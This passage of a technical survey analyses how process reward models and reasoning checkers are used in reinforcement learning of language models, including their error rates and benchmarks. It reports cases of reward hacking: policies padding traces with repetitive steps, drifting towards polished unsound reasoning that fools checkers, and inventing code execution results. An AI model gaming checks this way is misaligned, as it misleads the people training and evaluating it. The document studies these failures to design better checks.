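Sun and colleagues justify the dynamic rule with an argument about variance, or how widely the rewards scatter. They treat the return as the sum of a true value *r\**, which the reasoning justifies, and random noise ξ. When a policy makes money by luck, they argue, its reasoning will score near 0, so the rule multiplies the gain by about 0.5. This multiplies the variance by 0.25, which they describe as damping the reward signal by 75%. When the reasoning is sound and scores near 1, the rule multiplies the signal by 1.5. They conclude that the ratio of signal to noise improves.

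The 75% applies to the variance, not the reward. The lucky gain still receives half its original reward, so the lucky winner in the example keeps a positive advantage.

A more serious problem is that multiplying a return scales its signal and its noise together:

$$0.5\,(r^* + \xi) = 0.5\,r^* + 0.5\,\xi$$

The ratio between the two parts stays the same, including for well-scored gains, where the factor of 1.5 that amplifies the signal also multiplies the noise variance by 2.25. If half the gains score 0 and half score 1, the noise variance rises by 25% on average.

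The argument also covers only gains, because Sun and colleagues think that is where reward hacking occurs. At a score of 0, the rule doubles losses. The factors for gains and losses average 1.25 at every score. If a pick has no true value and its return is normally distributed luck, the variance of the dynamic reward is 1.56 to 1.77 times that of the plain return, depending on the score.

GRPO makes the overall scale of the rewards irrelevant. If every rollout for a prompt gains money and has a score of 0.1, the rule multiplies every return by 0.6. The group's average and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the advantages are the same as they would be without a check. The fixed rule's bonus also cancels when every rollout has the same score. Either rule can therefore influence training only through differences in score within a group.

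A more standard way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the return of a single sample is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of how good an action is, and that subtracting a baseline makes it less noisy. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, whereas the dynamic rule changes what the policy is trained to maximise.

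That can still be an improvement, but only if the score tracks the true value of the reasoning and not luck. The judge doesn't receive the return, so it can't give winners higher scores directly, but luck can still affect the scores indirectly. If the same few companies have good news and rising prices throughout the training period, well-supported recommendations of those companies will also be the lucky ones. A trace can also report strong earnings accurately and have no true value, because the share price already reflects them. The variance argument depends on lucky picks having low scores, which an experiment would need to establish.

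### Why the pass rates change during training

The rate *f* is an average over all the unsound traces the policy writes. Suppose that three quarters of them are crude inventions, which pass 8% of the time, and the rest are polished traces that cite real passages but draw the wrong conclusion, which pass 96% of the time. The average is 0.30. The polished traces get more reward than the crude ones, so training makes them a larger share of the unsound traces. If the crude ones disappear, *f* rises to 0.96 even though the checker hasn't changed. With *t* still at 0.9, the ratio *t/f* falls from 3 to 0.94, and the check slightly favours unsound reasoning.

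The damage from this depends on the outcome reward. In the maths task above, nine in ten of the polished but unsound rollouts would still fail because their answers are wrong. In the stock-picking task, a sound rollout would both make money and pass the check 49.5% of the time, and an unsound one 48% of the time, so the gate would barely distinguish them. Using the score only for selection doesn't remove the problem, because the polished traces with successful outcomes stay in the training data while the crude ones drop out.

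Rad and colleagues note that the two rates may drift, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. The conclusion that errors affect the speed of learning but not its end point holds only if *t* stays above *f* throughout.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show how quickly a fixed checker can stop being useful. They trained models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately built errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors, which occur at the same rate whatever the model writes, mostly delayed learning. In another run, the program wrongly accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all rollouts then received the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy levelled off.

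A third type of error made the program accept any output containing a chosen word. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with an exact checker. With "python", the model began to write code and invent the result of running it. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an exact checker. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the program initially accepted very few wrong answers.

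These experiments tested answer checks with planted errors, not process scores based on evidence. They also don't show that every false pass spreads. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depends on how often the policy already produces the trigger and how much advantage the trigger brings. An error that occurred only half the time the trigger appeared did not spread. Gupta and Joshi also cite a coding experiment in which faulty tests inflated the training reward, but the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

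If the two rates were known, the reward could be corrected for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) subtracts *f* from each verdict and divides by *t* − *f*, so that the corrected reward averages 1 for correct outputs and 0 for incorrect ones. With artificial errors at an *f* of 0.1 and a *t* of 0.8, models trained this way performed nearly as well as those trained on exact rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that the correction must come after GRPO's group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. The correction also depends on the current rates, so an estimate made before training becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

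### When no policy can game a proxy

A process score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property that the trainer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never make the true result worse.

The paper's main theorem shows that this kind of safety is almost impossible to achieve. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that some policy's probabilities can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all the policies identically. Any proxy that is informative but imperfect can therefore be gamed on such a set.

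A checker that passes sound traces more often than unsound ones can still rank two policies in the wrong order, because a policy's value is an average of its rewards, weighted by how often it earns each one. Suppose a checker passes 90% of sound traces, 50% of polished unsound ones and 8% of crude unsound ones. A policy that writes half sound and half crude traces passes 49% of the time. Another that writes 40% sound and 60% polished unsound traces passes 66% of the time, although its reasoning is sound less often. The second policy scores higher because the checker passes polished unsound traces much more often than crude ones.

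The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and policies that choose each action from the current state alone. Language models can meet these conditions if the state is the prompt plus everything written so far and the action is the next token, as in Yang and colleagues' description. A limit on length keeps the number of states finite. It is less clear that language models meet the requirement for an open set, because a network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible texts and so can't change the probability of each text independently. For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example where an unhackable proxy exists and another where none does.

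The theorem still applies when training is limited to good policies, because it covers the set of all policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. It also applies when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, provided the policy can still move in every direction within that neighbourhood. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the proxy but doesn't remove the disagreement.

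The result is different for a finite list of policies, such as a few saved versions of one model. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has an informative proxy that differs from it but never reverses its ranking of the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular checker is such a proxy.

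The main theorem also does not predict that training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". In the example with pass rates of 90%, 50% and 8%, the policy with the highest score writes only sound traces, so training that reached the highest possible score would end well despite the misranked pair. If the polished traces passed 96% of the time, the policy with the highest score would write only polished traces. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases because it concerns only whether a misranked pair exists, not whether training would reach it.

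It also leaves out causal reliance, meaning whether a policy's decisions depend on its reasoning traces. Two policies could differ only in this respect and still produce the same texts equally often, so every reward computed from those texts would give them the same value.

Rad and colleagues' equation requires fixed error rates to predict where training ends, and this theorem does not account for the path training takes. There is no general account of errors that a policy learns to trigger under GRPO. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field. They recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

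## How accurately checkers judge fixed reasoning traces

Most studies measure a checker on a fixed set of traces. People or a stronger model label the traces, and researchers count how often the checker agrees with the labels. Because the traces are fixed, these figures measure the checker's accuracy before any policy has adapted to it during training.

### A filter applied to 2,000 solutions

Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit. A model must find the smallest number of weighings that will identify it. The model weighs the first two coins against the other two as if genuine coins would balance, when one side should weigh 3 grams and the other 8. Its final answer of two weighings is still correct.

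This example comes from Ye and colleagues, who tested their PROF filter on 2,000 solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote before reinforcement learning. Claude judged 26.28% of the correct solutions to be flawed, and dropping the lower-scored half removed 65.88% of those. For every 1,000 correct solutions, Claude judged about 263 to be flawed, of which the filter removed about 173 and kept about 90.

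| | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 737 | 263 | 26% |
| Dropped | 327 | 173 | 35% |
| Kept | 410 | 90 | 18% |

The filter removes 66% of the flawed solutions but also 44% of the sound ones. Dropping half of the solutions at random would remove 50% of each. In PROF, losing sound solutions only wastes computing time, because the update ignores whatever the filter removes. A gate with the same cut-off would do more harm, since it would treat 327 sound solutions as failures.

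These figures depend on labels from Claude, itself a language model. If Claude caught every real flaw but wrongly flagged a tenth of the sound solutions, 18% of solutions would actually be flawed before filtering, not 26%. Claude and the PRM might also flag the same valid but terse steps, which would make the filter look more accurate than it is. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Claude can't fully replace careful human judgment, for instance in spotting subtle unsupported jumps.

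### Agreement with people and between checkers

Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every trace passes. Two checkers that each pass 95% of cases at random agree on about 90% of them. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means that the checkers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

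Liu and colleagues compared CRAFT's judge with two human annotators, who applied the judge's four tests to 500 traces. The traces came from answering questions in MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several documents. On average, the judge and the humans agreed on 93.0% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.78. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts, with the human verdicts taken as correct.

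| Link | Agreement (%) | Kappa | Sound traces the judge passed (%) | Flawed traces the judge passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to reasoning | 94.2 | 0.81 | 96.6 | 16.1 |
| Declared documents to reasoning | 90.0 | 0.70 | 95.6 | 29.2 |
| Reasoning to answer | 96.2 | 0.86 | 97.6 | 11.3 |
| Document text to claims | 91.6 | 0.75 | 95.7 | 23.1 |

The judge agreed with humans 91.6% of the time on document text, but it passed 25 of the 108 traces in which humans found unsupported claims. Its overall pass rate of 80% is close to the humans' 78% because its wrong rejections offset most of its wrong acceptances. A policy's average score can therefore look right even when many individual rewards are wrong.

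The judge did worst at deciding whether the reasoning cites only documents on the declared list. A program could do most of this check more reliably by extracting the cited document numbers and comparing them with that list.

The 500 traces come from a policy that had trained on this judge's reward, so the judge's error rates may reflect what the policy learned. Without the same comparison on traces from the untrained policy, we can't tell whether the rate rose or fell to 23% during training.

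Zhou and colleagues mostly compared automatic checkers with each other. They evaluated Search-R1-7B, a search policy whose training method VERITAS builds on, using Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. When deciding whether a thought uses the retrieved text, the LLM judge and the smaller reward model trained to imitate such judgments agreed on 88% of cases, with a kappa of 0.69. When deciding whether a search query follows from a thought, the judge and the entailment model agreed on 95% of cases, but kappa was only 0.06.

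Zhou and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the scarcity of negative cases, since each checker accepted nearly all the queries, but that explains only part of it. The judge passed 93.5% and the entailment model 95.1%. At this level of agreement, those rates would give a kappa of about 0.51. A kappa of 0.06 would require them to accept about 97% on average, so the published figures may cover different sets of cases. With so few bad queries, the 95% agreement is little evidence of whether the entailment model would catch one.

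One of the VERITAS researchers labelled 100 examples for whether the model's reasoning reflected the text it had retrieved. The reward model matched 91 of these labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 85. The difference could be due to chance, and a labeller from outside the project would have made the test more independent.

In *FinTradeBench*, Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026) use a stricter design to test a judge of financial answers. They first calibrated the judge against an expert's ratings of accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. They then froze its instructions and scoring before comparing it with human reviewers on new answers that they had not used to tune it. The reviewers did not know which model had written each answer.

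Agrawal and colleagues also control what evidence the judge gets. They compare a model's answers with and without retrieved documents. If the judge got only the evidence each answer had used, it would have more facts for confirming the answers written with documents. They therefore give the judge the same company filings and market data for both answers, limited to what was available at the time the question refers to. One question asks whether Nvidia's pullback in July 2025 was a buying opportunity, although the stock did not pull back that month. Three of four leading models accepted the premise. With price data, a judge could detect the mistake even if the answer cited no prices.

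Trade-R1 selects evidence by its similarity to each output, so it may check two rollouts that pick the same stock against different passages. Using the same passages for every rollout that picks a given stock would remove that difference. But FinTradeBench's judge rates finished answers, so even close agreement with people would not show that it can judge the steps of a reasoning trace.

### Planted errors in medical reasoning

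Some serious errors are rare in natural traces, so Zheng and colleagues planted errors in sound reasoning to build MedPRMBench, which first appeared in April 2026. They took questions from seven medical collections, some with expert explanations and others with model-generated ones. They turned each explanation into a chain of steps and marked prerequisites and safety checks. Language models then corrupted selected steps, a program compared the original and corrupted versions to locate the changes, and 86 physicians reviewed the candidates.

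The benchmark's evaluation set has 6,500 questions, each with one sound and one corrupted chain, and labels for 113,910 steps. Its 14 error types include additions, such as redundant steps, distractors and invented findings; alterations, such as wrong medical facts, changed numbers and reversed causes; and omissions, such as a missing safety check or too narrow a list of possible diagnoses. Two physicians who independently labelled a sample agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69, so even expert labels leave some doubt about which steps are wrong.

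The main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. Each F1 score combines the share of those steps that a checker finds with the share of its verdicts of that kind that are right. The table covers the corrupted chains. The two approximate figures are estimates from the other published results.

| Checker | Wrong steps caught (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) | PRMScore |
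|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.7 | 15.9 | 39.0 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7 | 96.4 | 46.8 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8 | about 40 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | about 75 | 75.4 |
| PRM trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7 | 95.2 | 86.6 |

QwQ-32B catches more wrong steps than any other checker in the table, but it is nearly useless as a checker because it rejects correct steps almost as often. Meditron3-8B accepts almost every step. Med-PRM's low score comes mainly from rejecting correct steps. The comparison may be unfair to Med-PRM, because the benchmark doesn't supply the retrieved evidence it normally takes as input.

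Zheng and colleagues' own PRM, trained on other questions with the same kinds of planted errors, performed best. It flagged a step in only 2.0% of the sound chains and flagged the first wrong step in 92.3% of the corrupted ones. A gate that rejected every trace with a flagged step would therefore pass 98% of sound chains and at most 7.7% of corrupted ones. But corrupted chains contain 3.3 wrong steps on average, which gives a checker several chances to catch each chain, so a policy's trace with a single subtle error would be harder to catch.

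The trained PRM caught 97.5% of the altered numbers but only 68.8% of the missing safety checks, 67.2% of the wrong medical facts and 53.4% of the missing prerequisites. Retrieved medical texts might help with the wrong facts, but less with the omissions.

The trained PRM caught 81% of wrong steps in chains based on expert explanations, but 69% in chains based on model-generated explanations, which more closely resemble what a policy writes. In 700 hard cases, the planted error was mild and left the final answer unchanged, so an outcome reward would miss it. Eight of nine leading models did worse on these cases than on the full set, and the average drop across all nine was 1.5 points.

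### Right answers with flawed derivations

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) tests checkers on errors that models made naturally. The benchmark draws on more than seven million problems from university textbooks and exams. One model removed questions without a clear answer. Three others attempted the rest, and a problem stayed in if at least one of them reached the reference answer. Several models then wrote solutions.

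To find difficult cases, Wang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judge each solution eight times, and kept only the solutions on which its verdicts disagreed. Eighteen experts gave each of the remaining 2,530 solutions two labels, one for whether the final answer is correct and one for whether sound reasoning also leads to it. A solution with a correct answer but a flawed derivation is a "lucky guess". For example, a model might calculate the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for its circumference, $2\pi r$, and still get $4\pi$.

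Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the combined judgment of answer and reasoning, at 88.6%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 81.6%, and CompassVerifier-32B, a model built to compare answers, scored 73.3%. These scores overstate how well the models check reasoning. Wang and colleagues report lucky guesses (correct answers with flawed reasoning) in 16.98% of the responses they labelled, and the published detection rates are consistent with a subset of 429 responses, also 17% of the benchmark. A checker that judged every answer correctly but ignored the reasoning would therefore score about 83%, higher than GPT-OSS-120B's score.

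GPT-OSS-120B caught 45.9% of the lucky guesses, and CompassVerifier caught 4.7%. The first figure is hard to generalise because the selection method removed flaws that GPT-OSS-120B always or never catches, leaving cases on which its verdicts vary. Its detection rate on ordinary solutions could be higher or lower.

### Whether better checkers led to better policies

Wang and colleagues then used several of these checkers in training. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base for 300 steps each with PPO, which estimates the expected reward with a second network, whereas GRPO uses a group average. The reward was 1 if a rollout's answer was correct and the checker accepted its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained another pair of policies with GPT-OSS-120B judging only the answers. The last two columns give the average accuracy on seven tests of mathematics, science and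 general knowledge.

| Checker | Answers judged correctly (%) | Answers and reasoning judged correctly (%) | Lucky guesses caught (%) | 8B policy (%) | 14B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7 | 73.3 | 4.7 | 34.17 | 40.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 75.2 | 22.1 | 34.40 | 42.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 | 77.3 | 29.4 | 37.16 | 42.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0 | 79.7 | 36.8 | 41.26 | 44.82 |
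| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 | 81.6 | 45.9 | 41.70 | 47.07 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, answers only | – | – | – | 37.12 | 43.15 |

Checking the reasoning as well as the answer raised the 8B policy's average score from 37.12% to 41.70% and the 14B policy's from 43.15% to 47.07%. This is good evidence that a checker can help even if it misses more than half of the difficult lucky guesses. The 14B policy's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 28.85% to 37.14%, but its score on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, fell from 41.26% to 31.60%. Wang and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent and don't explain this drop. They also report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance.

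The choice of checker mattered about as much as the decision to check reasoning. The 14B policy had a lower average when Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B checked both its answers and its reasoning than when GPT-OSS-120B checked only its answers. Adding a weak check of the reasoning may therefore help less than judging the answers better.

Across the five checkers, accuracy on the combined judgment closely predicted the trained policies' average scores. The share of variation explained by a straight-line fit, $R^2$, was 0.937 for the 8B policy and 0.920 for the 14B policy. Recalculating $R^2$ using accuracy on answers alone gives 0.55 and 0.44, while using the share of lucky guesses caught gives 0.81 and 0.85. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that a checker's ability to judge reasoning matters beyond its ability to judge answers. However, five checkers are too few for a strong test, and they also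 differ in size and general ability.

All the tests after training scored final answers. The policies may have reached more right answers because their reasoning improved. But the comparison doesn't include an audit of their traces, so it can't show whether the share of lucky guesses fell or whether the policies learned to write lucky guesses that GPT-OSS-120B would accept.

### Traces that a fixed collection misses

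Agreement between two checkers can depend heavily on which policy wrote the traces. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that require several facts, Zhou and colleagues' judge and entailment model agreed on about 83% of Search-R1-7B's queries but only about 49% of those from DeSA-3B, a smaller search policy. The judge accepted 36% of DeSA-3B's queries and the entailment model accepted 64%, so at least one checker was often wrong about them. Training can also move a policy towards traces that a previously accurate checker misjudges.

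Training also changes how common flaws are. After ordinary GRPO training on final answers, Ye and colleagues found flaws in 8% of correct answers on test problems, compared with 26% in the audit before training. The two audits used different problems, so training may not account for the whole difference. A checker's error rate measured before training may not apply afterward, because the remaining flaws may be harder to catch.

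Choosing among finished traces is a harder test of a checker than a benchmark is. Zheng and colleagues had three models write 64 solutions to each medical question and used their trained PRM to pick the best one. In five of six comparisons, this gave fewer correct answers than a majority vote. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points. Voting averages out some of the PRM's mistakes, whereas picking the highest score can select a solution because the PRM overrates it. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection at every update and makes the model more likely to produce the selected traces.

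A fixed collection of traces may not include rare ones that fool the checker. Suppose one trace in 10,000 always fools it. A benchmark of 2,530 traces would then have a 78% chance of containing none. If each training batch in Wang and colleagues' experiment held 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, 300 steps would produce about 307,000 rollouts. Around 30 of them would fool the checker even if the share of such traces never grew, and each of those with a correct answer would earn the full reward.

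## Training experiments with step checks and no retrieval

Training experiments can show how a policy behaves once its reward depends on a checker. Mathematics and programming suit them well because a program can test the final answer. If the process score rises while accuracy stays flat, the policy is probably gaming the checker. The experiments in this section retrieve no documents and differ mainly in how the process score enters training, so they can be used to compare blends, gates and selection.

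### DeepSeek-R1's case against step scores

In January 2025 DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to write long reasoning traces largely from outcome rewards. Its technical report lists process reward models (PRMs) among the approaches that did not work, for three reasons. First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and people cannot label steps at the required scale. Third, using a learned PRM encourages reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up with the policy takes more computation and complicates the training. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches.

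The report describes the developers' experience with these attempts but gives no figures. A later study of PRM robustness, from March 2026, supports the point about reward hacking. It found that policies trained only on PRM scores reached near-perfect PRM scores while their accuracy stagnated. More recent methods therefore tend to keep the outcome reward and limit what the PRM can add to it.

### How PROF selects rollouts

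PROF, the filter whose audit found flaws in about a quarter of correct solutions, uses a PRM only to choose which rollouts to train on. The policy generates eight rollouts for each prompt, and PROF keeps four. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The PRM scores each step, where a new line starts a new step, and PROF averages the scores. It subtracts 10 from the average if the rollout has only one step or at least 30, which ranks that rollout below all the others.

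PROF ranks right and wrong answers separately and tries to keep two of each. It keeps the right answers with the highest process scores. For the wrong answers there are two versions. PROF-Pos picks them at random, while PROF-Both is meant to keep those with the lowest scores and drop wrong answers that contain mostly sound steps. (Taken literally, the printed algorithm does the opposite, because it reverses the sign of these scores and then keeps the lowest. The paper's abstract and introduction make the intention clear.)

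Suppose six of eight rollouts are right, and those six have process scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. PROF keeps the two with the highest scores and both wrong rollouts. If GRPO then calculates advantages over these four, each wrong rollout gets −1 and both right ones get +1, even though their process scores differ.

The balancing rule weakens the filter on hard problems. When only one or two of the eight rollouts are right, PROF keeps them whatever their scores, so it can't remove a lucky guess. GRPO gives these rare successes the largest advantages. When all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the four that PROF keeps have equal rewards, so the policy learns nothing from them.

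### Accuracy under blending and selection

Ye and colleagues trained three policies on mathematics problems. They compared PROF with outcome-only GRPO and with a blend that adds 0.8 times the average step score to the outcome reward. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on five mathematics tests.

| Policy | Before training | Outcome only | Blend | PROF-Pos | PROF-Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
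| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 11.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

For all three policies, the blend did worse than outcome rewards alone, and PROF-Pos did better. PROF-Both had the highest average for the 7B model but did worse than outcome rewards alone for LLaMA. The PRM was trained on solutions by Qwen models, so it may score LLaMA's less reliably. That would also explain why the blend hurt LLaMA's results so much.

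PROF's advantage on the 7B model is less secure than it appears from the averages. Most of the 1.8-point gain comes from one test, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. The average gain on the other four tests is about 0.6 points, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 20.6% to 17.5%. AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 each contain only a few dozen problems, and without repeated training runs it is hard to know how much of these changes is due to chance.

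PROF also had eight rollouts per prompt to choose from, while GRPO had four. When both methods used 16 rollouts and similar amounts of compute, PROF was still ahead by almost 2 points. Dropping rollouts at random, with the same balance of right and wrong answers, was only slightly better than GRPO, so the PRM's ranking seems to matter. Another experiment used RAFT++, an algorithm that trains only on right answers. Doubling the number of rollouts from four to eight raised its average from 35.3% to 37.8%, and having PROF choose four of those eight brought a smaller gain, to 39.3%.

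Replacing the PRM with a smaller and weaker one, Skywork-PRM-1.5B, changed little. With the 7B policy, PROF-Pos averaged 51.0% and PROF-Both 50.5%. The blend scored 47.5% with the weaker PRM and 47.3% with the stronger one, although Ye and colleagues write that it lost accuracy with the weaker one. The stronger PRM therefore did not improve the blend in this experiment, and PROF scored higher than the blend even with the weaker PRM. Both PRMs specialise in mathematics, however. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which tests step rewards on a wider range of reasoning tasks, warns that PRMs trained only on mathematics have limited value outside it.

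### How the policy gamed the blend

Under the blend, the 7B policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices of the next token are, collapsed towards zero. Its outputs grew longer as it filled them with wordy, repetitive steps. On one test problem, it worked through every detail at length but still miscalculated a power.

A policy can raise its average step score with this kind of padding. Suppose a trace has three steps that score 0.9 each and two doubtful steps that score 0.3 each, for an average of 0.66. If the policy adds ten harmless restatements that score 0.98 each, the average rises to 0.87 because the doubtful steps, though still there, make up a smaller share of the trace.

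Giving the process score a small weight doesn't reliably limit the problem, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group of rollouts. If every rollout for a prompt is right, the outcome rewards are equal and only the process scores affect the advantages. Four rollouts with process scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 then have advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, whatever the weight. The policy learns as strongly from that difference of 0.02, which may come from noise or padding, as it would from the only right answer in a group of four.

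Other ways of combining step scores have different weaknesses. *The Imitation Game* uses the lowest step score when it rewards a policy with a PRM. Padding can't raise that score, but each additional step is another chance for a misjudgment to lower it. In PROF, filtering by the lowest score gave an average accuracy of 50.9%, compared with 51.7% for the mean. By default, *BoT-GRPO* (2026) gives no credit to any step after the first error. This prevents a policy from making up for an early mistake with many correct steps, but only if the checker catches the mistake.

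### Why selection is harder to game

PROF rewards a rollout 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, whatever the PRM's score for its steps. A high process score can only get a rollout with a right answer included in the update. Padding may still get it included, but further padding brings no extra reward.

Selection still pushes the policy towards traces that the PRM scores highly. If three of six right answers are padded and the PRM scores them above the three concise ones, padded traces take both places and the concise ones get no reinforcement. PROF's policies learned to write more steps than those trained with plain GRPO.

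This pressure increases with the number of rollouts to choose from. Ye and colleagues kept four rollouts per prompt but varied the number the policy generated from 4 to 16. As that number grew, accuracy rose and then fell, which they attribute to a trade-off between better reasoning and reward hacking. Accuracy held up longer with PROF-Pos, until 12 rollouts, because the PRM influences only which correct answers it keeps. A filter strict enough to remove most flawed solutions may therefore cause some of the same problems as a blend.

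The comparison also favors PROF because it penalizes traces with 30 or more steps, which directly discourages padding among right answers. The description of the blend includes no such penalty, and the blend might have done better with one. Without that test, we can't tell how much of PROF's stability comes from selecting rollouts and how much from penalizing very long ones.

Evidence that PROF improved the reasoning itself is modest. Claude audited correct answers to test problems and found flaws in 8% of those from the GRPO policy and 6% of those from the PROF policy. Ye and colleagues do not say how many answers were audited, so we can't tell how uncertain this difference is. They also generated eight completions from each intermediate step of the solutions and counted how many reached the right answer. Success rates were higher for PROF on all five tests, by 9.2% to 37.4%, though unsound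 steps can also lead to right answers.

### Paying for reasoning only when the code works

A gate can keep the process score as part of the reward but restrict when it counts. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, which an earlier version called *Posterior-GRPO*, use this approach to train models that write programs. Their policy first writes its reasoning, then the code. It gets 1 for using the required format and another 1 if the code passes all the tests. Only code that passes can earn a process score *s*, between 0 and 1, for the reasoning:

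$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + R_{\text{tests}} \times s$$

A correctly formatted response therefore always earns 1 if its program fails, and between 2 and 3 if its program works. If the reasoning score were simply added in every case, a failing program with a perfect reasoning score would earn as much as a working program with a reasoning score of 0.

The score comes from a reward model trained to compare better and worse versions of the same reasoning. Another language model wrote these versions, for instance by removing redundant steps or inserting a factual error or a gap in the logic. On 219 pairs of reasoning traces checked by hand, the 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the better trace 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7%, so the task is hard, but the reward model is still a weak checker.

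The policy trained with ReCode averaged 58.5% over nine coding results, compared with 54.9% for the one trained with outcome and format rewards. A model trained on mathematics with the same reward model improved from 48.0% to 51.5%, although nearly two thirds of that gain came from solving about two more problems on AIME 2024. On one benchmark, ReCode's coding policy used 23.4% fewer tokens than the outcome-only policy, whereas padding would have increased token use.

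Two further runs tested whether the gate was necessary. When Fan and colleagues added the process score to the reward without a gate, the process score climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. With the strict gate, the process score rose slowly and stayed moderate. A softer gate, which multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed, did better than addition but worse than the strict gate. The runs lasted only 500 steps and were evaluated on a single benchmark, but they isolate the effect of the reward formula fairly well because nothing else changed.

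The gate has no effect when every program passes. Only the process scores then differ, and GRPO enlarges even small differences among them. Fan and colleagues see this as a benefit because the policy can keep improving its reasoning on problems it has already solved. But on those problems the policy can also learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, even if the reasoning is no better, without losing any reward for correctness. An independent audit of the traces would show whether the reasoning improved, but the published evidence is mainly test results and a few examples. In one example, the reasoning from ReCode's policy covers negative inputs when checking for perfect squares, while the outcome-only policy's reasoning does not.

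### Using a PRM only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate*, published in May 2026, uses the PRM in the opposite situation, only when all the rollouts for a prompt are wrong and the outcome reward offers no guidance. If at least one rollout is right and at least one is wrong, it uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. Prompts with only wrong answers are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got only wrong answers on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a collection of competition problems. After one pass through the data with GRPO, the figure was still 39.9%.

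The table compares the situations in which a process score can affect the update.

| Answers in the group | Blend | PROF | ReCode | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Score decides | No effect | No effect | Score decides |
| Some right, some wrong | Score adds to every reward | Score selects rollouts | Score adds to right answers | No effect |
| All right | Score decides | No effect | Score decides | No effect |

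VeriGate doesn't combine the step scores into one number per rollout. Instead, it credits each step with its own score and those of all later steps. If $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step *k* of rollout *i*, and the rollout has $S_i$ steps, then step *j* receives

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

VeriGate takes each step's sum, subtracts the average over all steps in the group, and divides by the standard deviation of those sums. It uses the result as the advantage for every token in that step. The idea is that a good step should lead to more good steps.

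The experiments with the 1.5B policy test the gate unusually directly because they include versions with and without it. Outcome-only GRPO had an average accuracy of 24.8% on six tests, calculated from the published scores.

| How the PRM's scores enter | On every prompt | Only when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores as the reward | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's sums over later steps | 21.7 | 27.8 |

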